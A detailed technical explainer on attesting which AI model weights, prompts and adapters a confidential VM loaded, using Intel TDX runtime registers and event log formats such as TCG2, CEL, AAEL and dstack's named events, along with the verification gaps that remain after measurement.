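The interface is a directory of eight files, `/sys/devices/virtual/misc/tdx_guest/measurements/`. Four are read-only: `mrtd:sha384` and the three fields that the host fills in at launch. The other four are `rtmr0:sha384` to `rtmr3:sha384`.

Reading an RTMR file returns the register's current value. When a program writes to the file, the kernel passes the bytes to the TDX module, which extends the register with them rather than overwriting it. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2025), each write must start at the beginning of the file and contain 48 bytes. If a program writes a 32-byte SHA-256 digest, the kernel returns an error and leaves the register unchanged.

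The kernel lets only one program write at a time, so writes can't interfere with each other. It doesn't hash files, keep an event log or store the name of the program that made each write. Applications have to do all of this and agree on what an entry means.

Programs with permission can write to all four RTMRs, including those that the boot process uses. If a program extends RTMR2 after boot, replaying the firmware's log no longer produces the register's value. An attacker can use this to make the guest fail verification until the next restart, but not to hide a modified kernel, because the earlier measurements still affect the register's value.

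### Recording a model's digest

Suppose the agent server is about to load its first model. A small recording program can put the model's digest in RTMR3 as follows:

1. It writes a manifest with the digests of the weights, the system prompt and the server's other files, and saves the exact bytes for the verifier.
2. It hashes the manifest with SHA-384, which gives 48 bytes.
3. It locks its log file and reads the current value of RTMR3.
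4. It appends an entry to the log with the register's name, the digest and a description such as "load model A".
5. It writes the 48 bytes to `rtmr3:sha384` in a single operation.
6. It reads the register back, checks the value and releases the lock.
7. When a verifier sends a nonce, the program requests a quote and returns it with the log and the manifest.

In a Linux shell, steps 2 to 6 look roughly like this, without the lock:

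```
cd /sys/devices/virtual/misc/tdx_guest/measurements
sha384sum /models/manifest.json | cut -c1-96 | xxd -r -p > /run/digest
cat 'rtmr3:sha384' > /run/before
# append the log entry here
dd if=/run/digest of='rtmr3:sha384' bs=48
cat /run/before /run/digest | sha384sum
xxd -p -c 48 'rtmr3:sha384'
```

The second line converts the 96 hexadecimal characters that `sha384sum` prints into the 48 bytes they represent, which is the format the register takes. The last two commands print the expected and actual values, which should match.

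If the register's value hasn't changed when the program reads it back, the write failed and the program can try again. If the value changed to something unexpected, another program has extended RTMR3 without taking the lock, and the log is now missing an entry.

The program logs each entry before extending the register because it might crash between the two steps. The log would then contain one extra entry, which the program can detect by replaying the log when it starts again. It then extends the register or removes the entry. If the program extended the register first and crashed before logging, the log would lack a digest that the register covers. Replay would then fail until the guest restarted, unless someone could work out the missing digest.

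The program should also finish recording before the model loads. Some model file formats can contain executable code, and code from a malicious file could interfere with a recording program that ran later. Xing describes the same order for containers, where software extends a register with a container image's measurement before running the image.

For step 7, the program uses a separate Linux interface that also works on other confidential VMs. It creates a directory under `/sys/kernel/config/tsm/report/`, writes 64 bytes of report data, including the nonce, to the file `inblob`, and reads the quote from `outblob`.

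In the driver code in Xing (2025), in *[PATCH v5 5/5] virt*, the kernel asks the TDX module for a report with the current registers and the report data, then sends it to the hypervisor and waits up to 30 seconds by default. On the host, a protected Intel program called the Quoting Enclave signs the report, and the hypervisor returns the resulting quote. The host can therefore delay or withhold a quote, but it can't change the register values without the verifier detecting it.

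### Fitting a SHA-256 digest into the register

Many publishers list SHA-256 digests for their model files, and these are 16 bytes too short for an RTMR. The operator has several ways around this:

- Hash the file again with SHA-384. This is the most direct method, but the verifier needs a SHA-384 digest to compare, and has to compute one from its own copy if the publisher doesn't supply it.
- Hash the 32-byte digest itself with SHA-384 and extend the register with the result. The log entry has to include the original SHA-256 digest, so that the verifier can repeat the calculation.
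- Add 16 zero bytes to the end of the digest. This works if both sides agree on it, but a verifier that expects the second method will get a different register value.
- List the SHA-256 digests in a manifest and hash the manifest with SHA-384.

The manifest is usually the best choice because the verifier can compare each file with the publisher's list and needs to calculate only one new digest. For a single digest, the second method follows Intel's firmware library, where a function hashes data of any length with SHA-384 and extends the chosen register with the result.

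Hashing a SHA-256 digest again or padding it does not make it stronger, because two weight files with the same digest would still produce the same register value.

### Who can extend the register

Intel's *tsm-mr.c* (2025), the kernel code behind the files, lets any program read the registers but only the file's owner write to them. Unless someone changes it, the owner is root, the administrator account, so an inference server running under an ordinary account can't record its own models.

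The operator could give that account permission to write, but an attacker who took over the inference server could then add entries too. It is safer to run the recording program as a separate service under the root account. The inference server sends this service a request to record a model, and the service reads and hashes the files itself. If the service accepted a ready-made digest, a compromised server could supply any digest.

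Xing suggested "virtual" registers for cases where several applications need to record events but only RTMR3 is free. On the agent server, the recording service could keep one virtual register for weights and another for prompts, both as ordinary values in memory. Whenever it extends one of them, it logs a line with the virtual register's name and the new digest, and extends RTMR3 with a hash of that line. The verifier first replays the log for RTMR3, then uses the logged lines to compute each virtual register and compares the results with the separate logs for weights and prompts.

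This lets a verifier that checks only weights ignore the contents of the prompt log. Bottomley objected that it adds another layer and another tool to every verification. An operator with a single recording service can avoid the extra work by keeping one log and labelling each entry as a weight or a prompt.

### After model B replaces model A

Suppose the agent server starts with model A on Monday and switches to model B on Wednesday, and the recording service extends RTMR3 each time. In the toy register, A's manifest has the digest 12 and B's has the digest 30. The register holds 12 on Monday. On Wednesday it holds 53, the remainder when 10 × 12 + 30 = 150 is divided by 97.

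A verifier who asks for a quote on Thursday receives the value 53 and a log that lists A and then B. This proves that somebody extended the register with A's digest and then with B's. It doesn't prove that B now answers requests, because other events would leave the same log and the same value:

| What happened | Entries in the log | RTMR3 | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server replaced A with B | A, B | 53 | B |
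| The server loaded B and kept A in memory too | A, B | 53 | Either |
| The service recorded B, but B failed to load | A, B | 53 | A |
| The server switched to B and then back to A, recording both | A, B, A | 57 | A |
| The guest restarted and loaded only B | B | 30 | B |

The operator can't remove A from the record when the server unloads A. Extending the register with A's digest again only adds another entry, as the fourth row shows. A verifier that expects RTMR3 to equal the value for B alone will therefore reject a server that properly replaced A with B.

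The server can also record when it unloads a model, by hashing a short text such as "unloaded model A" and extending RTMR3 with the result. The log would then list A loaded, A unloaded and B loaded, which rules out the case in the second row of the table if the server's code accurately records what it does. The server could also put the current model's digest in the report data of each quote. The TDX module can't check whether the unload record or the digest is accurate, so the verifier has to examine the program that produces them and confirm from MRTD and the other registers that the guest runs that program.

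### Entries for files that nobody loaded

As with a TPM, a program can extend the register with the digest of an approved model and then load something else, because the TDX module receives only the 48-byte digest, not the file it was computed from.

Suppose an attacker gains root access to the agent server on Friday. The attacker loads unapproved weights without recording them, then adds an entry for the approved model A to the log and extends the register to match. The log now lists A, B and A, and replaying it produces the register's value. A verifier that checks only the last entry will wrongly accept this as a return to model A.

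Xing is right that nobody should trust a guest running a malicious program, but that doesn't help the verifier notice the program. If the attacker got in through a bug in the approved inference server, the boot registers still have their expected values. The best defence is to keep other programs from being able to extend RTMR3. The operator can ship a fixed guest image with no remote login and only one program that extends RTMR3, and the verifier can check the image through MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2.

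An attacker with that access still can't erase entries from before the attack, such as one recording an unapproved model. The record is therefore more reliable for events before the attack than for those after it.

### Restarts and lost history

The host can clear the record by restarting the guest. According to Xing, the runtime registers reset to known values, such as zeros, whenever the host builds a guest. An operator could run an unapproved model on Tuesday night, restart the guest before morning and load model A. A quote on Wednesday would contain a fresh nonce and a correct register value, and the log would list only A.

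A verifier can guard against this by requesting quotes regularly and saving the logs. It also needs a way to recognise a restart. For example, the guest can create a new random key at every boot and include a digest of the public key in the report data. If Wednesday's key differs from Tuesday's, the verifier can tell that either the guest restarted or another guest answered, but it still can't recover the earlier log.

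If the key is the same in two quotes, the guest has not restarted between them, and the later log covers everything that its software recorded in that time. If the key has changed, the verifier cannot rule out that the operator ran any number of short-lived guests in between. A customer who needs an unbroken history has to treat every restart as a new server and verify it before sending more requests.

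## Event log formats and the naming of AI artifacts, from 2024

The operator of the agent server made up the entry "load model A", so a verifier written by someone else can't know what it means. Linux doesn't supply a format for entries, because its interface for TDX registers has no log. Operators can choose among several existing formats, which differ most in how much of an entry the register protects.

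### What an entry has to contain

To replay an entry and understand it, a verifier needs five things:

- the register index, which determines which simulated register to extend
- the event type, which determines how to read the rest of the entry
- a name for the artifact and its role, such as "system prompt"
- the digest that the software sent to the register, as opposed to the register's value afterwards
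- an exact statement of which bytes the software hashed, so that the verifier can compute the digest from its own copy

The last item causes a surprising amount of trouble. A system prompt looks the same on screen with or without a final line feed, but the two versions have unrelated digests. Standards writers can make mistakes here too. The Trusted Computing Group's *Canonical Event Log Format* (2020), a draft for public review, defines a timestamp event whose value goes into a register. It gives the unit as seconds in two passages and milliseconds in a third, so two programs that follow the draft could record the same moment with different bytes.

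### A true digest beside a false name

Suppose the agent server has two approved system prompts. The public prompt forbids the model from running code, and the testing prompt, meant for staff, allows it. In the toy register from earlier, the public prompt's digest is 7 and the testing prompt's is 9.

The server loads the testing prompt and extends an empty register with 9. Someone then changes the name in the log from "testing prompt" to "public prompt". Replaying the log still gives 9, the digest is on the approved list, and the customer believes the model can't run code.

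If the server also hashes the name, the verifier can detect a changed name. Suppose "public prompt" is numbered 3 and "testing prompt" is numbered 5, and the server extends the register with 10 × name + digest. For the testing prompt, whose digest is 9, the server extends the register with 59. The edited entry names the public prompt, so it replays to 39, which doesn't match.

A verifier could also catch the false name by keeping a list of each digest's role, but this fails when one file can have two roles. The same small model might answer customers on one server and screen their requests on another, and only the name would distinguish the two uses.

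The software also has to mark where the name ends. If it only joined the name and the digest, "adapter-1" followed by "2f…" would give the same bytes as "adapter-12" followed by "f…". Formats prevent this by including lengths or reserving a separator character.

Hashing the name protects it only from later editing, not from a recording program that writes the wrong name in the first place.

### The firmware log, TCG2

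PC firmware writes its log in a format usually called TCG2, which the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) defines. According to a comment in QEMU's source code, firmware in confidential VMs uses the same structure. This entry comes from a real machine, with the digests shortened:

```
register  0
type      8 (EV_S_CRTM_VERSION)
digests   SHA-1    c42fedad…
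          SHA-256  d4720b40…
size      16
data      1efb6b540c1d5540a4ad4ef4bf17b83a
```

The entry records the version of the first firmware code to run. Its digests are hashes of the 16 data bytes, so a verifier can check the data against them. In an EV_POST_CODE entry, however, the digest covers a piece of firmware code, and the data is only a hint about what that code was. The hash never includes the type number. The Trusted Computing Group warns that an attacker can change every event type and some of the data, and that verifiers must not trust any field they haven't checked.

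An AI operator could still use TCG2. *The Realm Measurements Log*, a design note on Arm's confidential VMs, describes EV_EVENT_TAG, an event type for operating systems and applications. Each event of this type contains a tag number and free-form data, and Linux already uses the type to record the initial file system. An operator could choose a different tag number for weights, but another company might choose the same number for prompts.

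The design note also says that the programs writing these logs seem to put arbitrary values in the data field, and that a verifier should usually be able to look up the digest and ignore the data. This is probably fine for a kernel image but works less well for an adapter, whose scale setting may appear only in the data.

### The Canonical Event Log

The Trusted Computing Group designed the Canonical Event Log (CEL) to hold records from different sources in one form. Each record has a number, a register index, one or more digests, and content.

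The record number is the main addition. TCG2 entries are not numbered, because firmware writes a limited set of entries one after another in memory. An operating system keeps adding entries and may have to move old ones to other storage. With record numbers, a verifier can put the records back in order and notice a missing one. Each register has its own count, which starts at zero when the TPM starts.

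The specification includes this example, in which a CEL record wraps an IMA entry:

```
record    1
register  10
digest    SHA-1 4680a218…
content   template     ima-ng
          file digest  sha256:64a98199…
          path         /usr/lib/systemd/systemd
```

The SHA-1 digest is IMA's template hash, which does not cover the template name. CEL has no general rule about what a digest covers, so the owner of each content type, called its custodian, chooses which parts of the content to hash. CEL also defines a second IMA type whose digest covers the entire content. Two records can therefore look alike even though the register protects more of the content in one than in the other.

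### Google's container events

Confidential Space, a Google service that runs a customer's container in a confidential VM, adds its own type of event to CEL. The software library's documentation, pkg.go.dev's *cel* (2025), lists these events under content type 80. According to a comment in the code, the CEL specification still needs to reserve that number.

The events include the container's image reference, image digest, restart policy, arguments and environment variables. They go into PCR 13 on a TPM or RTMR3 on Intel TDX. The record lists RTMR3 as index 4 because it follows the firmware log's numbering.

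Suppose the operator starts the agent server's container with an environment variable called MODEL set to A. Following the library's definitions, the content of that record would be these 17 bytes in hexadecimal:

```
50 0000000c 05 00000007 4d4f44454c3d41
```

The first byte is 80, Google's content type, and the next four hold the length of what follows, 12 bytes. Those 12 bytes contain the number for an environment variable (5), the length of the text (7) and the text itself, "MODEL=A". The library hashes all 17 bytes, so any later change to the type, name or value would break replay.

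The entry shows only that the container started with this setting, not that the program inside loaded model A.

### The format dispute of 2024

In February 2024, kernel developers disagreed over whether Linux should keep a log for runtime registers and what format it should use. James Bottomley wanted TCG2 because existing tools could read it. He thought IMA's separate format had been a mistake and didn't want to repeat it. Dan Williams asked whether this was a chance to move IMA to a shared format too.

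Cedric Xing objected that the TCG2 specification defined event types only for firmware, and suggested a text file with one event per line. The kernel would extend the register with a hash of each line, and the first word of the line would be a web address where readers could find the syntax of the rest. Bottomley replied with a link to a web comic in which people try to replace 14 competing standards and end up with 15.

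Xing then raised two objections to CEL. The first was that the specification assigns a number to each content type, so a new application has to wait for one. systemd had no number and wrote the word "systemd" instead, which in Xing's view meant that its log wasn't really CEL. The second objection was that CEL hashes only some bytes of an entry, and the content type determines which ones. A verifier must therefore understand every content type in a log to check the log's integrity.

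The second objection is partly right. A verifier can replay a CEL log without understanding any content type, because every record includes the digest that went into the register. But it can't confirm that the content beside an unfamiliar digest is genuine. That may not matter much for a kernel image with a well-known digest, but it often matters for AI artifacts, because a role, a revision or an adapter's scale may be recorded only in the content. Bottomley's preferred format, TCG2, has the same weakness.

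Williams, by contrast, worried that if the kernel kept no log, every application would invent its own format. Williams thought the kernel would then fail to provide the stable interface it should.

Xing replied that a 15th standard might combine the existing 14 but probably couldn't accommodate the 16th application, so the kernel should define only how to store and hash an entry and leave its meaning to the application. A program would pass the kernel a finished entry and a register number. The kernel would hash the entire entry, extend the register and append the entry to the log unchanged.

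The slide deck *Linux ABI for RTMR* describes two options closer to existing standards. One is a simplified TCG2 log. The other is a CEL log in which every record has the same content type and the kernel hashes whatever data the application supplies. The second would have addressed much of Xing's objection, because a verifier would need to know only one hashing rule.

In March 2024, Xing took the design to Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs containers in confidential VMs, and described it to the kernel developers as compatible with CEL. In April, Dan Middleton of Intel replied to Xing on the kernel list that the container developers seemed to agree the format would work for them. That September, Xing returned to the kernel developers with a text log based on the format and described the log as incompatible with TCG2.

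Neither side got its format into the kernel. Bottomley's tools still work for the firmware's log, and Xing's idea survived in the container project.

### The Attestation Agent Event Log

The format that came out of this is the Attestation Agent Event Log (AAEL), named after the guest program that records events for other software. Confidential Containers' *Specification for Attestation Agent Event Log* defines a plain text file. Here is a short example with the digests abbreviated:

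```
INIT/sha384 000000…
github.com/confidential-containers PullImage {"image":"alpine","digest":"sha256:0c0c0c…"}
```

Each event is a single line with three fields separated by spaces:

- The domain identifies whose definitions apply.
- The operation is the kind of event within that domain.
- The content holds the details.

The domain and the operation can't contain spaces, so the boundaries between fields are clear. When the agent keeps the log in this form, it extends the register with a hash of the entry, which covers all three fields. The container project's own events must use JSON, a common text format for structured data, without optional spaces.

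The INIT line gives the register's value when the log starts. Bottomley had pointed out that two separate logs for one register won't replay. Xing's answer was to record this value at the start of each log, so a verifier can check that the second log begins where the first ends.

A verifier should accept only a starting value it knows from elsewhere, such as zeros for an unused RTMR3 or the result of replaying the firmware log. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could remove entries without changing the result of replay. In the toy register, extending with 12, 45 and 7 gives 12, 68 and finally 8. The operator could delete the first two entries, which record the weights and the inference server, and write "INIT 68" above the third, and replay would still give 8.

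Two other details need agreement outside the file. The program that requests an entry can choose its register, but the line doesn't include the register's index. The default is PCR 17, which the agent translates to another register on machines without a TPM. The specification also requires a line feed at the end of each line without stating whether the hash includes it.

Confidential Containers would prefer to store these entries in a log that the kernel maintains. The kernel developers haven't settled on one, so the project specifies AAEL as a standalone format and warns that parts of it may change. If an agent puts the entries in a TCG2 log instead, the TCG2 record supplies the register index.

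### dstack's named events

dstack, the container system whose verifiers can use either a log or a launch field, also includes the name in the hash. Phala, a cloud company that uses dstack, describes a log of ten events in RTMR3. In the first version of the format, dstack computes each digest as

digest = SHA-384(0x08000001 || ":" || event name || ":" || payload)

The number at the start is the event type. The payload is the event's data. For the "compose-hash" event, the payload is a SHA-256 digest of the application's configuration file, which identifies the container images to run. The digest covers the model weights only if they are inside one of those images or if the configuration file lists the weights' own digest.

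The colons don't always show where the name ends and the payload begins. An event named "a" with the payload "b:c" gives the same bytes as one named "a:b" with the payload "c", so a verifier should reject names that contain a colon.

Phala's sample code for customers searches the log for "compose-hash" and compares the payload with the expected digest. The search returns only the first match, so the code would miss a second event with the same name. A verifier should replay the log and check that the name appears only once.

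With the second version of dstack's log, a relying party (the person or program that depends on the result) can check a single event, such as the configuration hash, and obtain the bytes that dstack hashed. The register still combines all the events, so the relying party needs the other events' digests to replay the log, but doesn't have to interpret their contents.

### Event types for weights, prompts and agents

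None of these formats defines an event type for model weights, system prompts or agent configurations:

| Format | What the digest covers | Events it defines | How an operator could record weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCG2 | The event data or something else, depending on the type | Firmware and boot events, plus a general type for applications | Choose a tag number |
| CEL | Some or all of the content, depending on the type | Log management, PC firmware, IMA | Wrap an IMA entry, or get a new content type |
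| Google's container events | The entire content | Container image, settings and launch | Put the digest in an argument or environment variable |
| AAEL | The entire entry | Pulling a container image | Define a domain and an operation |
| dstack, version 1 | The type, name and payload | Configuration hash, key provider and other named events | Choose an event name |

The CEL row is based on the 2020 draft. The Trusted Computing Group published version 1.1 of the format in October 2025, and its summary still lists only log management, PC firmware and IMA as content.

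Standards work on attesting AI has mostly addressed other questions. Das (2026), in *Beyond Attestation*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a control that decides whether a server may release sensitive model data such as internal activations. The draft explicitly defines no new claim for attestation tokens and no registry. Das also discusses another draft, for signed receipts that link a model's identity to a single inference. These receipts record one answer rather than what the machine loaded at start-up.

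A publisher can sign a manifest that lists a model's files and their digests. This gives the verifier expected values from a source other than the server's operator. The manifest covers only what the publisher released, so the log still needs an entry showing that the server loaded those files, what role they had, and what settings it used.

AAEL is probably the easiest of these formats to adapt, because an operator can choose a domain without asking anyone for a number. But two operators can use "model digest" to mean different things, such as a hash of the first weight file and a hash of a manifest. Operators therefore have to publish their definitions, and verifiers have to support each operator's definitions separately.

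### An illustrative startup log

The example log below uses AAEL syntax for the agent server on Intel TDX. The domain, operations and field names are invented, and the digests are shortened.

```
INIT/sha384 000000…
urn:example:agent Load {"role":"server","scheme":"file","digest":"51d0…"}
urn:example:agent Load {"role":"weights","model":"A","revision":"r7","scheme":"list","order":["weights-1-of-8.safetensors",…,"weights-8-of-8.safetensors"],"digest":"9be2…"}
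urn:example:agent Load {"role":"tokenizer","revision":"r7","scheme":"file","digest":"c77a…"}
urn:example:agent Load {"role":"adapter","revision":"2026-11","scheme":"file","scale":"2","digest":"08f3…"}
urn:example:agent Load {"role":"prompt-template","revision":"r7","scheme":"file","digest":"e41b…"}
urn:example:agent Ready {"status":"ok"}
urn:example:agent Load {"role":"system-prompt","revision":"12","scheme":"file","digest":"3d96…"}
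urn:example:agent Load {"role":"tools","revision":"4","scheme":"file","digest":"a25c…"}
```

The recording service hashes each line, excluding its final line feed, with SHA-384 and extends RTMR3 with the result. The last two lines appear when the first session opens.

**Hashing scheme.** The operator's published definitions explain the two values of `scheme`. For "file", the digest is the SHA-256 hash of the file's exact bytes. For "list", the service hashes each file with SHA-256, writes one line per file (the digest in lowercase hexadecimal, a space, the file name and a line feed), and hashes the resulting text with SHA-256. Without this definition, a verifier with perfect copies of all eight weight files might try several reasonable methods and still not get 9be2….

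The entry lists the file names in order because sorting rules differ and a different order changes the digest. Alphabetical and numerical order agree for eight files, but with twelve, a plain alphabetical sort puts `weights-10-of-12` before `weights-2-of-12`.

**Revision.** The verifier uses the label "r7" to find which published version to download and hash. The label isn't evidence about the files, since a publisher can move it to new ones. If the files under the label don't match the digest, the verifier should rely on the digest and ask the operator what happened.

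The **prompt template** is the pattern that joins the system prompt, the user's messages and tool results into the text the model receives. It is usually a small file that operators can easily forget to measure. A template that leaves out the system prompt would keep the operator's instructions from reaching the model, even though the entries for the weights and the prompt would both be correct.

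The adapter's entry also needs `scale`, because the file's digest doesn't cover that setting. The verifier should reject an adapter entry that lacks `scale` rather than use a default.

The verifier first checks that the INIT value is all zeros, then hashes each line exactly as received and replays the results. It shouldn't parse the JSON and write it out again before hashing, because JSON fields can appear in any order and reordering them changes the bytes.

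The `Ready` line separates start-up from later changes. If the operator loads another adapter on Wednesday, a new `Load` line appears after the `Ready` line, so the customer can see that the adapter was loaded after start-up.

A general verifier can replay this log without a definition of an adapter, as Xing wanted. A verifier that decides whether to send private data must be able to interpret every operation in the operator's domain. It should reject a server whose log contains an unrecognized line, such as `Patch`, until it can interpret that line, because the line might record a change to weights the server had already loaded.

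## Guest software that measures files before loading them, from 2024

Even a well-formed log entry is only as reliable as the program that wrote it, so the customer needs to know which program computed the hash, which program started that one, and so on back to something the processor measured.

During the 2024 dispute over TDX registers, kernel developers discussed a trusted agent that runs inside the guest, measures container images and extends an RTMR with the results. Sathyanarayanan, an Intel engineer, replied to a message that described the agent.

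### From the launch digest to the weights

On the agent server, under Intel TDX, the chain of trust works as follows:

1. The TDX module hashes the guest's firmware into the launch digest while the host builds the guest.
2. The boot software measures the kernel and its command line into the RTMRs before the kernel takes over.
3. The kernel reads the root hash of the system disk from the command line, and uses dm-verity to check every block that it reads from that disk.
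4. The recording service, a program on that disk, hashes the AI files and extends RTMR3.

The disk check blocks bad data instead of recording it, so no register has to list the thousands of files on the disk.

If the boot software fails to measure the command line, the host can prepare its own system disk and put that disk's root hash on the command line. The disk contains a recording service that always extends RTMR3 with the digest of the approved manifest A. The kernel checks the disk against the host's hash and finds no errors.

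| | Honest server | Server with the host's disk |
|---|---|---|
| Launch digest | Approved firmware | Approved firmware |
| Kernel measurement | Approved kernel | Approved kernel |
| Command line | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| RTMR3 | Manifest A | Manifest A |
| Model in memory | A | Any model the host likes |

The verifier can't see the last row, and the other rows are identical. Measuring the AI files more carefully wouldn't help, because the host supplied the software that measures them. The entries for the firmware and kernel are still accurate, but the entries after the gap can't serve as evidence.

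A verifier that doesn't check a register creates the same gap. Skipping a register can be tempting when a harmless update changes its expected values. According to Dstack-TEE's *Releases*, the dstack project's release notes, a new version of the guest firmware made 17 entries in RTMR0 instead of 13. dstack's key server failed to validate guests running the new image until a release in May 2026 added the new entries to its calculation. Ignoring RTMR0 would have ended the errors sooner, but the key server would then have accepted guests with altered firmware settings.

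### The gap between check and use

The recording service measures each file before the inference server loads it, but if the file can change in between, the server may load contents that were never measured. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

The host can exploit the gap between hashing and loading through the virtual disk, because it can see and count the guest's requests for data. If the recording service hashes the fifth weight file and the inference server then opens it again, the host can return altered bytes the second time. IMA wouldn't log a violation, because no program inside the guest wrote to the file.

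Linux often keeps recently read data in memory, so the second read often doesn't reach the disk. This defence is unreliable for a server with 160 gigabytes of weights, because Linux may drop the start of the first file from memory before the server finishes hashing the last.

A safer loader reads the file once into protected memory, hashes that copy, and builds the model from the same copy. The host can still send altered bytes, but the digest will then be computed from them. If the loader handles the files one at a time, it needs enough memory for a whole file, which is 20 gigabytes on the agent server.

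Guest software can save memory by reading a file in small pieces, adding each piece to a running hash and passing it on immediately. The server must then refuse all requests until the final digest matches the expected value. The loader also has to process data that it hasn't yet verified, so this method suits simple formats that contain only numbers and their names.

Mapping a file into memory doesn't create a safe copy. If a loader hashes a mapped file and then uses the same mapping, the host may still be able to change the data after it is hashed, because the kernel may reread parts of the file from the disk.

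The other safe method is to verify each block as the kernel reads it, with dm-verity or fs-verity. This also covers repeated reads, and the guest only has to measure the root hash in advance.

The table gives estimated times for reading and hashing the agent server's 160 gigabytes if the disk supplies 2 gigabytes per second, hashing keeps pace with the disk, and no data stays cached between reads.

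| Method | Data read before the first answer | Time | Extra memory | Effect if the host changes the disk after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash the file, then reopen it | 320 GB | 160 seconds | Very little | The server loads the altered data |
| Hash the copy in memory | 160 GB | 80 seconds | Up to 20 GB | None |
| Verify each block | 161 GB, including the hash tree | 81 seconds | Very little | The read fails |

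Verifying each disk block is usually best for the main weights, which rarely change. An adapter that arrives over the network after the read-only disk was prepared can't be added to that disk, so the loader should hash its copy of the adapter in memory.

### From the guest to the GPU

Large models usually run on a GPU, so the weights have to leave the CPU's protected memory. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, explain how this works with NVIDIA's H100 and H200, which have their own confidential mode. The guest and the GPU first agree on a secret key. The guest then encrypts the weights into a buffer that the host can access, and the GPU decrypts them. The encryption method, AES-256-GCM, also detects changes, so the host can't read the weights or alter them unnoticed in transit.

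Before sending anything, the guest should make sure that it is talking to a genuine GPU in confidential mode:

1. The guest sends the GPU a nonce.
2. The GPU returns a report with its measurements and the nonce. It signs the report with a key that it created at boot, and a key built into the chip certifies that signing key.
3. The verifier checks the certificates and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked.
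4. It reads the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's built-in start-up firmware, from the report and downloads NVIDIA's expected measurements for them.
5. It compares every measurement in the report with the expected ones.

The GPU's report covers firmware and drivers but not weights. Two GPUs holding different models can give reports with identical measurements.

Only the guest's software connects the two pieces of evidence, so the customer has to trust that the program that hashed the weights sent those same weights to the GPU it had checked. If the guest skips the check and the GPU isn't in confidential mode, the host may be able to change the model on the GPU while RTMR3 still contains the approved digest. Phala plans to add a boot-time check of the GPU's confidential mode to dstack's operating system. If the operating system doesn't make this check, the application or the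 customer has to.

The bytes on the GPU can also legitimately differ from the published ones. Schambach and colleagues, for example, tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 8-bit weights, in a form optimised for the H200. If an operator measures only the optimised file, its digest won't match those of the publisher's original files, so the verifier has to repeat the conversion or trust whoever did it. The guest can instead measure the original files and convert them itself, but then the verifier also has to trust the conversion program.

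### dstack's measurements before the release of keys

The security firm zkSecurity (2025) examined dstack's boot process in an audit that ran from 26 May to 13 June 2025.

The host starts the guest with dstack's firmware, kernel, initial file system and a system disk. The kernel command line contains the disk's root hash. The production version of the disk has no shell or remote login, which leaves an intruder with fewer tools. Once the operating system is running, a setup program copies the application's configuration files from a folder on the host into the guest and works from those copies.

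The main file, `app-compose.json`, lists the containers to start and how to start them. The setup program computes its SHA-256 digest and, if the host filled in MRCONFIGID at launch, stops unless the two agree. It then begins extending RTMR3. Phala's *How to Verify Your Application with MR-CONFIG-ID* (2026) gives the full sequence:

| Order | Event | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `system-preparing` | Empty |
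| 2 | `app-id` | A 20-byte identifier for the application |
| 3 | `compose-hash` | The SHA-256 digest of `app-compose.json` |
| 4 | `instance-id` | An identifier for this particular guest |
| 5 | `boot-mr-done` | Empty |
| 6 | `mr-kms` | The measurement of the key server that answered |
| 7 | `os-image-hash` | The digest of the operating system image, as the key server gives it |
| 8 | `key-provider` | The type and identity of the key server |
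| 9 | `storage-fs` | The type of file system on the data disk |
| 10 | `system-ready` | Empty |

The guest requests its keys between `boot-mr-done` and `mr-kms`. These keys include the key to its encrypted data disk, a signing key, and the key that decrypts its environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. The keys normally come from a separate key server in its own confidential VM.

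The guest measures the application's configuration before requesting keys because nobody can take back a key once the guest has it. RTMR3 already includes the configuration's digest when the guest makes its request, so the key server can refuse a guest that is about to start the wrong containers. If the guest received the keys first and measured afterwards, a malicious application could read the disk before anyone saw its digest.

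The sequence also limits what an attacker can do later. After start-up, RTMR3 includes all ten events, and no program can return it to the value it had after the fifth, `boot-mr-done`. A key server that requires the log to end with that event can therefore refuse a request from an application that an attacker took over after start-up.

The later events record which key server supplied the keys and what it returned. A guest may contact several key servers and use whichever answers, so `mr-kms` can differ between two boots of the same application. A customer therefore can't compute the final value of RTMR3 in advance and needs the log. Phala's *Verify Your Application* lists only `compose-hash`, `instance-id` and `key-provider` as events recorded during boot, but a verifier that replays only those will get the wrong value.

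By default, the application identifier (`app-id`) is the first 20 bytes of the digest of the original `app-compose.json`, and it stays the same when the operator later changes that file. A verifier that checks `app-id` but not `compose-hash` will therefore accept any version of the application that the key server allows.

### What the configuration digest covers

`compose-hash` covers weights inside a container image only if the configuration file names that image by its digest. If the file uses a label such as "latest", the weights can change while `compose-hash` stays the same.

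Phala claims that its full checklist leaves no security gaps and that nothing runs in the guest without measurement or verification. In its "proof", Phala argues that an attacker would have to alter some component, and that any alteration would make a check fail. This assumes that every input affecting the application is measured. But `app-compose.json` lists only the names of permitted environment variables, not their values. dstack also copies an optional user configuration file into the guest, and none of the ten events contains that file's digest.

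An operator who passes the system prompt in an environment variable can therefore replace it and restart the guest without changing `compose-hash`. The application has to record such a prompt itself.

### Application events in dstack since 2025

Containers in a dstack guest can't extend RTMR3 directly. According to Phala's *API Reference*, they use a local socket at `/var/run/dstack.sock` to ask the guest agent, a service that also returns quotes and derives keys. Phala says this agent records all ten start-up events, but in the code that zkSecurity quotes, the setup program records the first five before the agent starts.

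Applications record events by calling `emitEvent`, which takes a name and a payload and extends RTMR3. Phala introduced the call in version 0.5 of dstack, and zkSecurity listed it in mid-2025. The call has changed little since then, and the main changes have been to the system around it. Version 0.5.9, from April 2026, restricted the permissions on the event log and separated the simulator, which developers use for testing, from the code for real guests. dstack's newer log format changes how a verifier can check individual events.

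The simulator doesn't support `emitEvent`, so a developer can't fully test weight recording without a real TDX guest. zkSecurity also found that the guest agent started after the application's containers. An inference server that records its weights should therefore wait for the agent to respond before loading them.

The agent accepts whatever name and payload a container sends and doesn't hash any files. Any container that can reach the socket could record the digest of model A under the name "weights". The customer can see in `app-compose.json` which containers have access, but has to trust all of them. An operator can limit socket access to one container that reads and hashes the files itself.

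### The Attestation Agent in Confidential Containers

Confidential Containers uses a similar service, the Attestation Agent, which runs in the guest outside the application's containers and maintains the AAEL log. *Runtime Attestation*, a page in the project's documentation, describes how a workload can record arbitrary data through the agent. The workload sends an entry to the local address `/aa/aael`, and the agent logs it and extends the register.

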